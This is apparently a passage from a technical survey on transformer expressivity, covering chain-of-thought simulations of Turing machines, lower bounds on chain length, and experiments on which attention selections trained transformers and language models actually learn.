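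An averaging head computes the sum of the moves divided by the number of positions. The layer-norm hash cancels this division and also provides the queries and keys for comparing cells. A small extra term favours later steps. The head selects some step even if the machine has never been at the current cell, so it copies that step's cell code along with the symbol. If that code doesn't match the current cell's, the feed-forward network treats the cell as blank.

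Pérez and colleagues had already used this kind of lookup, but with a separate encoder for the input and with position encodings that contain $i$, $1/i$ and $1/i^2$. Merrill and Sabharwal need neither, but they require strict causal masking and allow each layer to normalise a chosen part of the vector instead of all of it.

The simulation also works without averaging. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) put the cell number into every written token, so a unique-hard head can do the lookup. Their machines either write or move in each step. If the context has at most $N$ positions, an earlier step scores $3N$ for a matching cell, another $2N$ for being a write, and up to $N$ more for being recent. A write to the right cell therefore scores more than $5N$, while any other step scores at most $4N$. However, the vocabulary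 and the width grow with $N$.

### How much power each length gives

If a Turing machine solves a problem in $t$ steps, a Transformer can solve it by writing about $t$ tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved limits on what a Transformer can compute this way. A Turing machine can simulate a Transformer that reads $n$ tokens and writes $t$ tokens. The simulation takes time of order $n^2 + t^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, because each token attends to all earlier ones. Alternatively, the Turing machine can store only the written tokens and recompute everything else, which takes memory of order $t + \log n$.

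For a fixed number of layers, average-hard attention and logarithmic precision, this gives the following picture:

| Tokens written | What the Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none, or of order $\log n$ | only problems in TC0 |
| of order $n$ | all regular languages and everything a Turing machine does in linear time, but nothing that needs much more than quadratic time or more than linear memory |
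| up to any power of $n$ | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

With no limit on the chain or on precision, such a Transformer can simulate any Turing machine.

Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether a chain of logarithmic length might let a Transformer compute slightly more than TC0. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it does not. If each token is one of two symbols, there are only $n^3$ different chains of $3\log_2 n$ tokens. A circuit can test all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the Transformer would have written.

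Unless TC0 equals NC1, a chain of thought whose length grows linearly with the input lets a Transformer solve problems it couldn't solve without one. One such problem is composing a list of rearrangements of five objects. The model can write the arrangement reached after each step as a single token, with one token for each of the 120 possible arrangements. The newest token then holds the current arrangement, so a head only has to fetch the next rearrangement from the input.

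*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) compares chain of thought with circuits instead of Turing machines. With constant precision and a width of order $\log n$, a Transformer that writes $T$ tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can. In the paper's experiments, writing intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, especially in models with few layers.

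### Random access

A Turing machine's step count is a poor guide to how many tokens a Transformer needs for an ordinary algorithm, because the machine has to move along its tape one cell at a time. Sorting $n$ items takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps on a computer with random access to its memory, but at least on the order of $n^2/\log n$ steps on a Turing machine with one tape. An attention head can reach any earlier token directly, and a Transformer that simulates each tape move makes little use of this ability.

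In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) use a Transformer to simulate a computer running a program. Whenever the program changes its memory, the model writes the address and the new value in binary. To read an address, one head selects the latest entry with that address and another fetches the value that follows it. The program counter, which records the current line of the program, is also stored as a memory entry.

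Let $w$ be the number of bits in a memory word, which grows like $\log(n+t)$ for a program of $t$ steps. Each step takes on the order of $w$ tokens, or $w^2$ if the program multiplies or divides. For a program of a million steps, that is about 20 or 400 tokens per step, ignoring constants, whereas going through a Turing machine can take up to a million. A chain that writes out a new word at every step needs at least on the order of $w$ tokens per step, so there is little room to shorten it.

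This construction uses unique-hard attention with rightmost tie-breaking and a width of order $w^2$, so longer computations need a larger model.

### Softmax, low precision and summaries

It is hard to carry these simulations over to softmax because the gaps between scores shrink as the chain grows. In the construction of Merrill and Sabharwal, the query and key weights would have to grow as a power of the context length. Brösamle and Eckstein compare how different constructions deal with this. The entries below are orders of growth for a machine that takes $t$ steps and uses $s$ cells:

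| Construction | Attention | Layers | Width | Bits per number | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | average-hard | constant | constant | $\log t$ | $t$ |
| *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* | softmax with rounding | constant | $\log t$ | constant | $t \log t$ |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | softmax | constant | constant | $t$ | exponential in $t$ |
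| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax with rounding | $\log t$ | $\log t$ | $\log\log t$ | $t$ |
| The same, with summaries | softmax with rounding | $\log s$ | $\log s$ | $\log\log s$ | $t$ |

Only Jiang and colleagues use softmax with the same parameters for every length. They simulate machines that store everything in a few counters and can be exponentially slower than Turing machines. The weakness of the 2024 construction is that its position encodings contain the whole circuit.

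Brösamle and Eckstein allow only $-1$, 0 and 1 as activations, so their Transformer cannot store the sum of the moves as an average. Instead, it writes out the position of the machine's current cell in binary at regular intervals. Later tokens start from this number and add the moves since then, one per layer. A binary search over the layers then finds the latest write to that cell.

All these chains keep every step in the context, even though most entries are soon out of date. The model can instead occasionally write a summary of the whole tape, the state and the current cell, then continue from this summary alone. If each segment is about as long as the summary it starts from, the total number of tokens stays of order $t$ (for a machine that reads its whole input) and the context stays of order $s$. More frequent summaries would multiply the number of tokens, and less frequent ones would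 let the context grow. When a long computation uses little memory, this context is much shorter than the full chain.

Solving Sudokus by search is such a computation. Brösamle and Eckstein trained a 12-layer model with summaries on puzzles whose search takes at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96 per cent of 10,000 test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest ones, which took between one and nine million tokens each. The segments are just as short in hard puzzles, so the model never has to select from a longer context than in training.

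### How short a chain can be

A model can compute the parity of $N$ bits by writing the running parity after each bit, which takes $N$ tokens. Amiri and colleagues proved that with unique-hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads, the number of tokens the model writes must grow in proportion to $N$.

Their proof extends Hahn's restriction argument to written tokens. Fixing a small share of the input bits makes every vector at the input positions depend on at most $c$ of the remaining bits. The proof then goes through the written tokens in order and looks, for each head, for the position that could reach the highest score:

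- If this position is in the chain, its vector can no longer change, because the proof has already dealt with it.
- If it is in the input, fixing at most $c$ more bits makes it reach that score, so the head has to select it.

With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, each token the model writes requires fixing at most $cHL$ input bits. If the chain's length grows more slowly than $N$, a constant share of the bits is still free once the chain and the answer are fixed. The model therefore can't compute parity, as in Hahn's proof, because flipping one free bit changes the parity but not the answer.

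Like Hahn's result, the theorem concerns growth and says nothing useful about a string of 500 bits. The same argument gives bounds for other tasks, again up to constant factors:

| Task | Tokens needed at least | Best chain given |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of $N$ bits | $N$ | $N$ |
| Middle digit of the product of two $N$-bit numbers | $N$ | $N \log N$, for all digits |
| Median of $N$ numbers | $N$ | $N$ |
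| Whether a path connects two points, given $E$ links among $V$ points | $E \log V$ | $E \log V$ |

If a regular language is in AC0, the Transformer needs no chain of thought to recognize it, and otherwise the chain must grow linearly with the length of the input.

None of these bounds is much more than linear, and stronger ones would be very hard to prove. A chain can simulate a Turing machine step by step, so a quadratic lower bound on the chain's length would imply one on the machine's running time. Nobody has proved such a bound for Turing machines with several tapes, even for NP-complete problems.

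What the model writes matters as well as how much. If it may write only dots before its answer, the dots give it more positions to compute at but store no results. Amiri and colleagues proved that to compute parity this way, the number of dots must grow faster than any power of $N$. With $2^N$ dots the model can do it, since each dot can compare the input with one of the $2^N$ possible strings.

### Whether the bounds hold for softmax

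The bounds of Amiri and colleagues do not apply to softmax attention in general. The proof requires heads that select a single position, and with enough precision a softmax Transformer can compute parity without writing any intermediate tokens. Like parity, multiplication and the median are in TC0, so circuit theory gives no reason to think they need a chain of thought.

Amiri and colleagues argue that softmax models need long chains in practice anyway. In all four tasks, changing one input bit often changes the answer, and Hahn and Rofin had shown that Transformers can represent such functions only with parameters that training rarely finds. Amiri and colleagues trained two-layer softmax models on parity with up to 500 bits, letting them write only every $k$-th running parity. The models succeeded for $k$ up to about 3. This result fits their argument, but the experiment tests only one way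 of shortening the chain. It is an open problem whether some softmax model could learn a chain that grows more slowly than the input.

The weaker bound that Steifer proved for softmax with constant precision comes from testing all possible chains in parallel. If the model writes at most $S$ tokens from an alphabet of $g$ symbols, there are at most $(g+1)^{S+1}$ chains. With constant precision, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can check each one, and the depth $d$ of the whole circuit does not depend on the input length $N$. Such circuits need a number of gates exponential in $N^{1/(d-1)}$ to compute parity, so $S$ must be at least of order

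$$N^{1/(d-1)}.$$

The depth $d$ increases with the number of layers, so the bound is very weak for deep models. With $d = 11$ and a million bits, the bound is only about four tokens, ignoring constants.

### Replacing written tokens with a recurrent layer

Steifer's hybrid model needs no chain of thought to compute parity, because its DeltaNet layer tracks the parity as it reads. Li and colleagues use a recurrent layer to simulate random access with a fixed width. Their Transformer stores each number as a layer-norm hash and has to write it out in binary. It can compute the last bit and the halved number, but it needs the halved number to compute the next bit, and a written 0 or 1 cannot contain it. A recurrent layer can carry that number to the next step, and so can a continuous chain of thought, in which the model passes on a vector along with each token. It is not known whether a fixed-width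 Transformer can simulate random access this efficiently with ordinary tokens alone.

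## Which selections trained transformers learn

The constructions so far show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues published a broad test of this gap. They derived predictions from seven theories for 19 task settings and compared them with the performance of small Transformers and pretrained language models.

### Seven theories and 19 task settings

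Five of the theories are based, respectively, on star-free languages, AC0, TC0, C-RASP and massively parallel computation. The sixth, BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracles), calls a task easy if, wherever the input is cut in two, the answer can be found from the second part, a short summary of the first part and a few tokens selected from the first part. The seventh, sensitivity theory, concerns what transformers learn in training rather than what their weights can express.

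In the main experiment, every network had four layers, four heads, a width of 256 and rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. Altabaa and colleagues trained separate networks for input sizes from 8 to 256, with 256 to 65,536 training examples and five random starts. They rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scores 0 and a perfect network scores 100 per cent, and counted a size as solved if any run reached 90 per cent.

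A second experiment trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. It covered 27 configurations (three model sizes with nine position encodings each), again with five runs. One successful run was also enough for a "yes" in this table, so a "yes" means that training can find a solution, not that it usually does.

| Task | Size seen in training | Longer inputs | Language models without reasoning |
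|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Parity | no | no | no |
| Parity of two fixed positions | yes | yes | not tested |
| Index lookup (the symbol at a given position) | yes | yes, for the first 20 positions | no |
| One induction hop | yes | yes | no |
| Two induction hops | only at size 8 | no | no |
| Three induction hops | no | no | no |
| Brackets of one kind, nested up to 4 deep | yes | no | no |
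| Brackets of one kind, any depth | up to size 64 | yes | no |
| Is a given link in a list of links? | no | no | yes |
| Does a path connect two points? | no | no | no |

Networks learned single selections well. They solved index lookup at every size, and one induction hop generalized to inputs of size 256 in 5 of the 27 configurations. They also learned majority, which requires averaging. Networks did much worse on many of the tasks with uniform attention, where a head cannot select by content.

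No theory matched all the results. On the sizes seen in training, predictions based on C-RASP were correct in 16 of the 19 settings, those based on star-free languages in 15, those based on AC0 and BAPO in 12 each, and those based on TC0 and massively parallel computation in 10 each. Sensitivity theory applies to only nine settings and was correct in six. Predicting that every task is hard would have been correct in 11 settings, so these totals are less impressive than they look.

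C-RASP has the highest total score, although it leaves out content-dependent selection. Two of its three wrong predictions were that index lookup and one-hop induction are hard. Most of its points came from tasks that networks failed to learn, often for reasons unrelated to the operations C-RASP lacks.

### Why two experiments on chained lookups disagree

A chain of two or three induction hops needs only three layers, so the four-layer networks had enough depth. But they solved two hops only at size 8 and never solved three. In 2024, Sanford and colleagues trained networks of similar size on the same task, and these did far better. Networks with four layers learned up to 4 hops, those with five learned up to 8, and those with six learned up to 16.

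| | Altabaa and colleagues | Sanford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 2 to 6 |
| Width | 256 | 128 or 256 |
| Input length | 8 to 256, one length per network | 100 |
| Number of hops | a separate network for each | random from 0 to 16, stated in the input |
| Positions with a training answer | the last one | all |
| Different training sequences | at most 65,536 | new ones at every step, 3.2 million in total |
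| Training steps | 2,048, with 256 sequences each | 100,000, with 32 sequences each |
| Position encoding | rotary | absolute |

Sanford and colleagues trained their networks on about 317 million answers in total, including those for positions where no answer exists. Altabaa and colleagues trained theirs on about 524,000, roughly 600 times fewer.

The number of different sequences probably matters less than the table suggests. Sanford and colleagues got almost equally good results when they trained networks repeatedly on the same 3,000 sequences. With 1,000 sequences, most networks overfitted, although deeper ones still did better on three hops. The likely causes are therefore the longer training, the answers at every position, and the mixture of easy and hard chains, but no experiment has varied these one at a time.

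The attention patterns suggest that the successful networks chained their lookups. In a six-layer network on a 16-hop task, a head in layer 1 attended to the previous position, and heads in layers 2 to 6 attended to the positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away. This is similar to the doubling construction, which would use 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops, but it isn't the same algorithm. A four-layer network got 61 per cent of the answers wrong on this task, and the positions its later heads attended to did not match any number of hops.

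### Why training can sharpen a head

*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains how gradient descent can turn soft attention into selection. The model has one head with a single trainable query $p$ shared by all inputs, much like the query of a special classification token. A fixed vector turns the head's output into a number whose sign should match a yes-or-no label.

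Suppose copying token $t$ alone would move the output towards the right label by $b_t$. (The paper calls this number the token's score, but it depends on the token's value and not on its dot product with the query.) The head's weighted average then has the benefit $\bar b = \sum_t \alpha_t b_t$. If $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss, gradient descent pushes the attention score $s_t$ in proportion to

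$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_t} = |\ell'|\,\alpha_t\,(b_t - \bar b).$$

Training raises the attention scores of tokens that help more than the current average and lowers the scores of the others. This shifts attention weight to the more helpful tokens, which raises the average until only the best token is above it.

Training keeps widening the gap between the scores, but more and more slowly. With two tokens whose scores differ by $g$, the losing token has a weight of about $e^{-g}$, and the gap widens at a speed proportional to that weight, so it grows like the logarithm of the number of training steps. Training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the gap, which is also the increase that keeps a head equally sharp on a sequence ten times as long.

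When several inputs share the query, those with the narrowest gaps soon dominate the gradient, because their losing tokens keep the most weight. Gradient descent therefore turns the query towards a direction that widens the narrowest gaps. If $a_i$ is the token to select in input $i$, and $k_{it}$ is the key of token $t$ in that input, this direction is the solution of

$$\min_p \lVert p \rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad p \cdot (k_{i a_i} - k_{it}) \ge 1 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } t \ne a_i.$$

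The solution is the shortest query that gives every selected token a gap of at least 1. It is the attention version of a support vector machine, a method that separates two groups of points with the widest margin.

In one of the paper's examples, the useful token has the key $(-0.1, 1)$ and the other two have the keys $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. The shortest query that scores the useful token at least 1 above each of the others is about $(-0.099, 0.990)$. It gives the useful token a score of 1 and the others scores of 0 and $-0.099$. If training makes this query ten times as long, the useful token gets 99.994 per cent of the attention weight.

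Tarzanagh and colleagues proved different parts of this account under different assumptions:

- If one token per input is strictly the best, the best query of length at most $R$ approaches the max-margin direction as $R$ grows. This describes the ideal solution and not the path of gradient descent.
- If all the other tokens in each input are equally unhelpful, gradient descent makes the query grow without limit from any starting point. With a single input, its direction also converges to the max-margin direction.
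- In general, gradient descent converges to a *locally* optimal selection if it starts close enough to that selection's direction with a long enough query. Each selected token then only has to be more helpful than the rivals whose gap is exactly 1 in the solution.

So a head can become very sharp and still select the wrong token. The right token must also be separable from the others. For a single input, this is the convex hull condition, but here the same query must work for every input.

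When the output vector is also trained, Tarzanagh and colleagues have results only for the optimal solution under each limit on the weights' size, not for gradient descent. If all the selected tokens lie on the final classifier's margin, attention and the classifier each approach their own max-margin solution. For an input that the classifier separates by more than the margin, the selected token's attention score only has to be at least as high as the other tokens' scores, not higher by a full margin.

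*Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) extends the account to mirror descent, a family of training methods that includes gradient descent, and to training the whole matrix that compares queries with keys. Each input has its own query, which is closer to a lookup. As before, the selected tokens need a gap of at least 1, and the analysis mainly concerns locally optimal tokens.

The theory still leaves out most of a Transformer, including its feed-forward networks and the interaction between layers. It also describes endless training, whereas real training stops after a limited number of steps. Tarzanagh and colleagues trained an image-recognition Transformer for 400 passes over its data, and attention from its classification token concentrated on fewer image patches as the query-key weights grew. The theory predicts this, but one network is not enough to rule out other causes.

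### Why training can miss a solution

The same gradient can fail to move attention toward the right tokens. If the answer is the parity of two bits, neither bit alone gives any information about it, so on average neither token helps until the head attends to both. In a chain of lookups, the token at the end of the first hop often doesn't help until a later layer can use it. This may be why chains are easier to learn when training also rewards shorter ones.

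The results on parity fit this explanation. Networks learned the parity of two fixed positions, but on inputs of 64 bits or more, at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each size. When the two positions varied with the query, the networks failed, although they could retrieve either bit by itself. Taking the AND of two retrieved bits was easier, since one bit alone carries information about the answer. Networks solved this task up to sizes between 16 and 64, with signs that more data would help.

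Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory from 2024 offers a more general explanation for parity. Altabaa and colleagues describe it as a theory of how strongly a function reacts to small changes in its input. For a yes-or-no function $f$ of $n$ bits, the average sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\text{number of bits of } x \text{ whose flip changes } f(x)\bigr],$$

where $x$ is a uniformly random string. Every flip changes parity, so its average sensitivity is $n$. Majority changes only when the vote is nearly tied, which makes its average sensitivity proportional to $\sqrt n$. For 101 bits, the values are 101 and about 8.

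Hahn and Rofin proved that a Transformer computing a function highly sensitive to its input must also be highly sensitive to its own weights. The effect of a single token fades on long inputs, so the network has to amplify it, and this is likely to amplify small errors in the weights too. The weights that compute such a function therefore lie in isolated, sharp minima of the loss, where a slight change ruins the result, so gradient descent is unlikely to find them.

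Altabaa and colleagues found that networks fail on parity even on their own training data. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, and in the largest runs each appeared about 2,000 times in training, yet training accuracy stayed between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent. A limit on expressivity can't explain this, since a network of that size could store all 256 answers. Sensitivity theory comes closer to explaining it, but the theory describes what happens as $n$ grows, and 8 bits is very short for such an effect to appear. The theory also applies only to yes-or-no functions of random bits, and it wrongly predicted that the parity of two retrieved bits would be easy.

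A better training procedure can get around the obstacle. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) first trained Transformers to write down every intermediate state of a simple machine, then removed more and more of these tokens. Their main test was keeping a running total modulo a fixed number, which is parity when that number is 2. The four-layer networks had far fewer layers than the 15 to 25 steps they had to simulate, and wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones with the same number of parameters.

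Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that a simplified one-layer Transformer can learn the parity of a small hidden set of positions in this way and eventually compute it without written steps. Learning the same function directly from inputs and answers is computationally hard. However, as the networks stopped writing steps, their accuracy fell on inputs from a different distribution.

Trained Transformers fail in another way on flip-flop strings, where they make occasional errors that Liu and colleagues called "attention glitches" in 2023. As in any search for the latest match, a single softmax head needs a range of scores that grows with the number of writes. Since gaps grow so slowly during training, we would expect the head to be sharp enough for most strings but to fail on rare ones with many competing writes.

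### Positional and symbolic heads

A head may find the right token by its position or by its content, and on short inputs the results can look the same. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) distinguish these by swapping tokens. The attention weights of a purely symbolic head move with the tokens, while those of a purely positional head stay at the same positions.

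Suppose a head gives two positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and these weights stay the same after the tokens trade places. The positional score for this swap is the cosine similarity between the old and new weights, which is 1. The symbolic score compares the new weights with the old ones in swapped order, 0.1 and 0.9, and is 0.22. The full scores are averages over many swaps, in which swaps that should move more attention count more. A head with uniform attention scores high on both because swapping changes nothing, so Urrutia and colleagues call a head pure only when one score is high and the other is low.

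Networks with 12 layers and one head per layer were trained on two tasks of one to four hops. In the number task, each number is how many positions to go back, and the chain ends when it reaches a letter. In the letter task, each token is a pair of letters, and "GD" leads to the pair that starts with D. Every sequence had 17 tokens, and the networks were trained to predict only the final answer.

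Both networks began with nearly uniform attention, and accuracy reached its maximum only once pure heads had formed. The number task needed positional heads to follow the numbers and symbolic heads to carry the result through the remaining layers. The network learned one hop first, then two, three and four, as more positional heads appeared. The letter task used only symbolic heads, and accuracy improved almost together for all hop counts because they all depended on a last-layer head that formed late.

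These networks learned four hops without being given an answer at every position, so learning chains doesn't require one. Like the networks of Sanford and colleagues, they trained on a mixture of short and long chains. Their training data contained 432,000 different sequences. The task was also easier than induction because each token contains a whole pair, so the network doesn't first have to fetch a neighbouring token.

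### What rotary encodings do to longer inputs

With one rotation angle $\theta$, a rotary encoding lets a head go back $\sigma$ positions by giving every token the same key and rotating the query by $-\sigma\theta$. From position $n$, position $j$ then has the score

$$\cos\bigl((n - j - \sigma)\,\theta\bigr),$$

which is highest at the right distance. But the cosine repeats, and as more positions become available, one of the wrong ones comes closer and closer to a full turn away. If we divide the circle into $n$ equal arcs, two of the $n+1$ angles $0, \theta, \dots, n\theta$ must fall into the same arc. Their difference is within $2\pi/n$ of a full turn, so Urrutia and colleagues conclude that the gap is at most

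$$\min\left\{1 - \cos\theta,\; \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}.$$

For a lookup by content, the head can instead place the letters around a circle at an angle $\omega$ from each other. Rotation is then only a disturbance, and a small $\theta$ keeps it weak. The gap is at most $1 - \cos(\omega - n\theta)$, which does not shrink at all if $\theta = 0$. With eight letters and the average angles that Urrutia and colleagues measured in the second layer of their trained networks, the bounds are:

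| Input length | Lookup by position, $\theta = 0.8$ | Lookup by content, $\theta = 0.0027$ |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.068 | 0.261 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.130 |

Urrutia and colleagues then lengthened the inputs by adding irrelevant tokens at the start. The letter network stayed above 90 per cent accuracy up to 850 tokens, 50 times the training length, while the number network barely generalised to longer inputs.

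The formulas correctly predict the direction of this difference but not its size. With the angle in the table, a wrong letter could tie with the right one about 290 tokens away, yet the trained network still worked at 850. Real rotary encodings combine many angles (64 in a head of this width), and slower rotations can keep letters distinguishable over longer distances. Several angles can also help a positional head, since a wrong position would have to be nearly a full turn away at every angle at once. The bounds therefore apply only to the one-angle constructions and don't prove that every rotary head must fail.

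### Lookups in pretrained language models

Pretrained language models are also better at selecting by content. Urrutia and colleagues gave GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 one-hop versions of both tasks, with instructions and examples but without reasoning. On the number task, every model's accuracy was below 50 per cent at 32 tokens and below 10 per cent at 100. On the letter task, every model stayed above 88 per cent at 32 tokens and above 65 per cent at 100.

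Altabaa and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without reasoning, the models reliably solved only two tasks, checking for a single item among the bits and searching for a given link, both of which depend on content. They could do index lookup and majority on short inputs but not at size 128.

Small networks trained on a single task showed the opposite pattern, learning index lookup and majority but not the search for a link. Pretraining must therefore matter as well as architecture. Ordinary text gives a model a lot of practice at matching names and phrases, but very little at finding the 73rd item in a list.

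A model that writes out its reasoning can number the items as it goes, which turns a lookup by position into one by content. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most settings up to size 128. The exceptions were the bracket tasks, binary addition and taking the AND of three retrieved bits. At least some of these failures come from the test itself, because the bracket tasks required an unusual answer format and up to 25 per cent of the responses on addition ran out of space. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

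### Expressivity, learning or position encoding

**Expressivity** is the best explanation when performance changes at the predicted size. In Sanford and colleagues' experiments, adding one layer roughly doubled the number of hops a network could learn, consistent with the doubling construction. This threshold is not absolute, since doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as an extra layer, perhaps because the vectors had more dimensions than the sequences had tokens and could store much of the input.

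Finding a path between two points in a graph is a less convincing case. The task is hard according to all the theories that apply, though some rely on unproved conjectures, and Altabaa and colleagues' networks did fail at it. But they failed even on graphs with eight points, where a limit that applies as inputs grow should hardly matter.

**Learning** is the obstacle when a network of the same kind succeeds after a change in training, as happened with parity and the search for a link. For the link search, Altabaa and colleagues placed the queried link before the list and added a training answer for every link in it. Networks then solved every size except 128, where the best run reached 87 per cent. The extra answers may not explain all of the improvement, because the new order also makes the task easier for a causal model by letting it compare each link with the query as it reads. On binary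 addition, results varied widely between random starts and improved with more data, which also suggests that learning is the obstacle.

**Position encoding** is the cause when a network handles the lengths it was trained on but fails on longer ones where another encoding works. In the length tests of Altabaa and colleagues, sinusoidal encodings did well on index lookup, and relative encodings did well on a single induction hop. For brackets of any depth, the only success was one of five runs with no position encoding and a marker at the start of the input. That network can count brackets without using their positions. The networks in the main experiment, which all used rotary encodings, failed on the same task beyond size 64.
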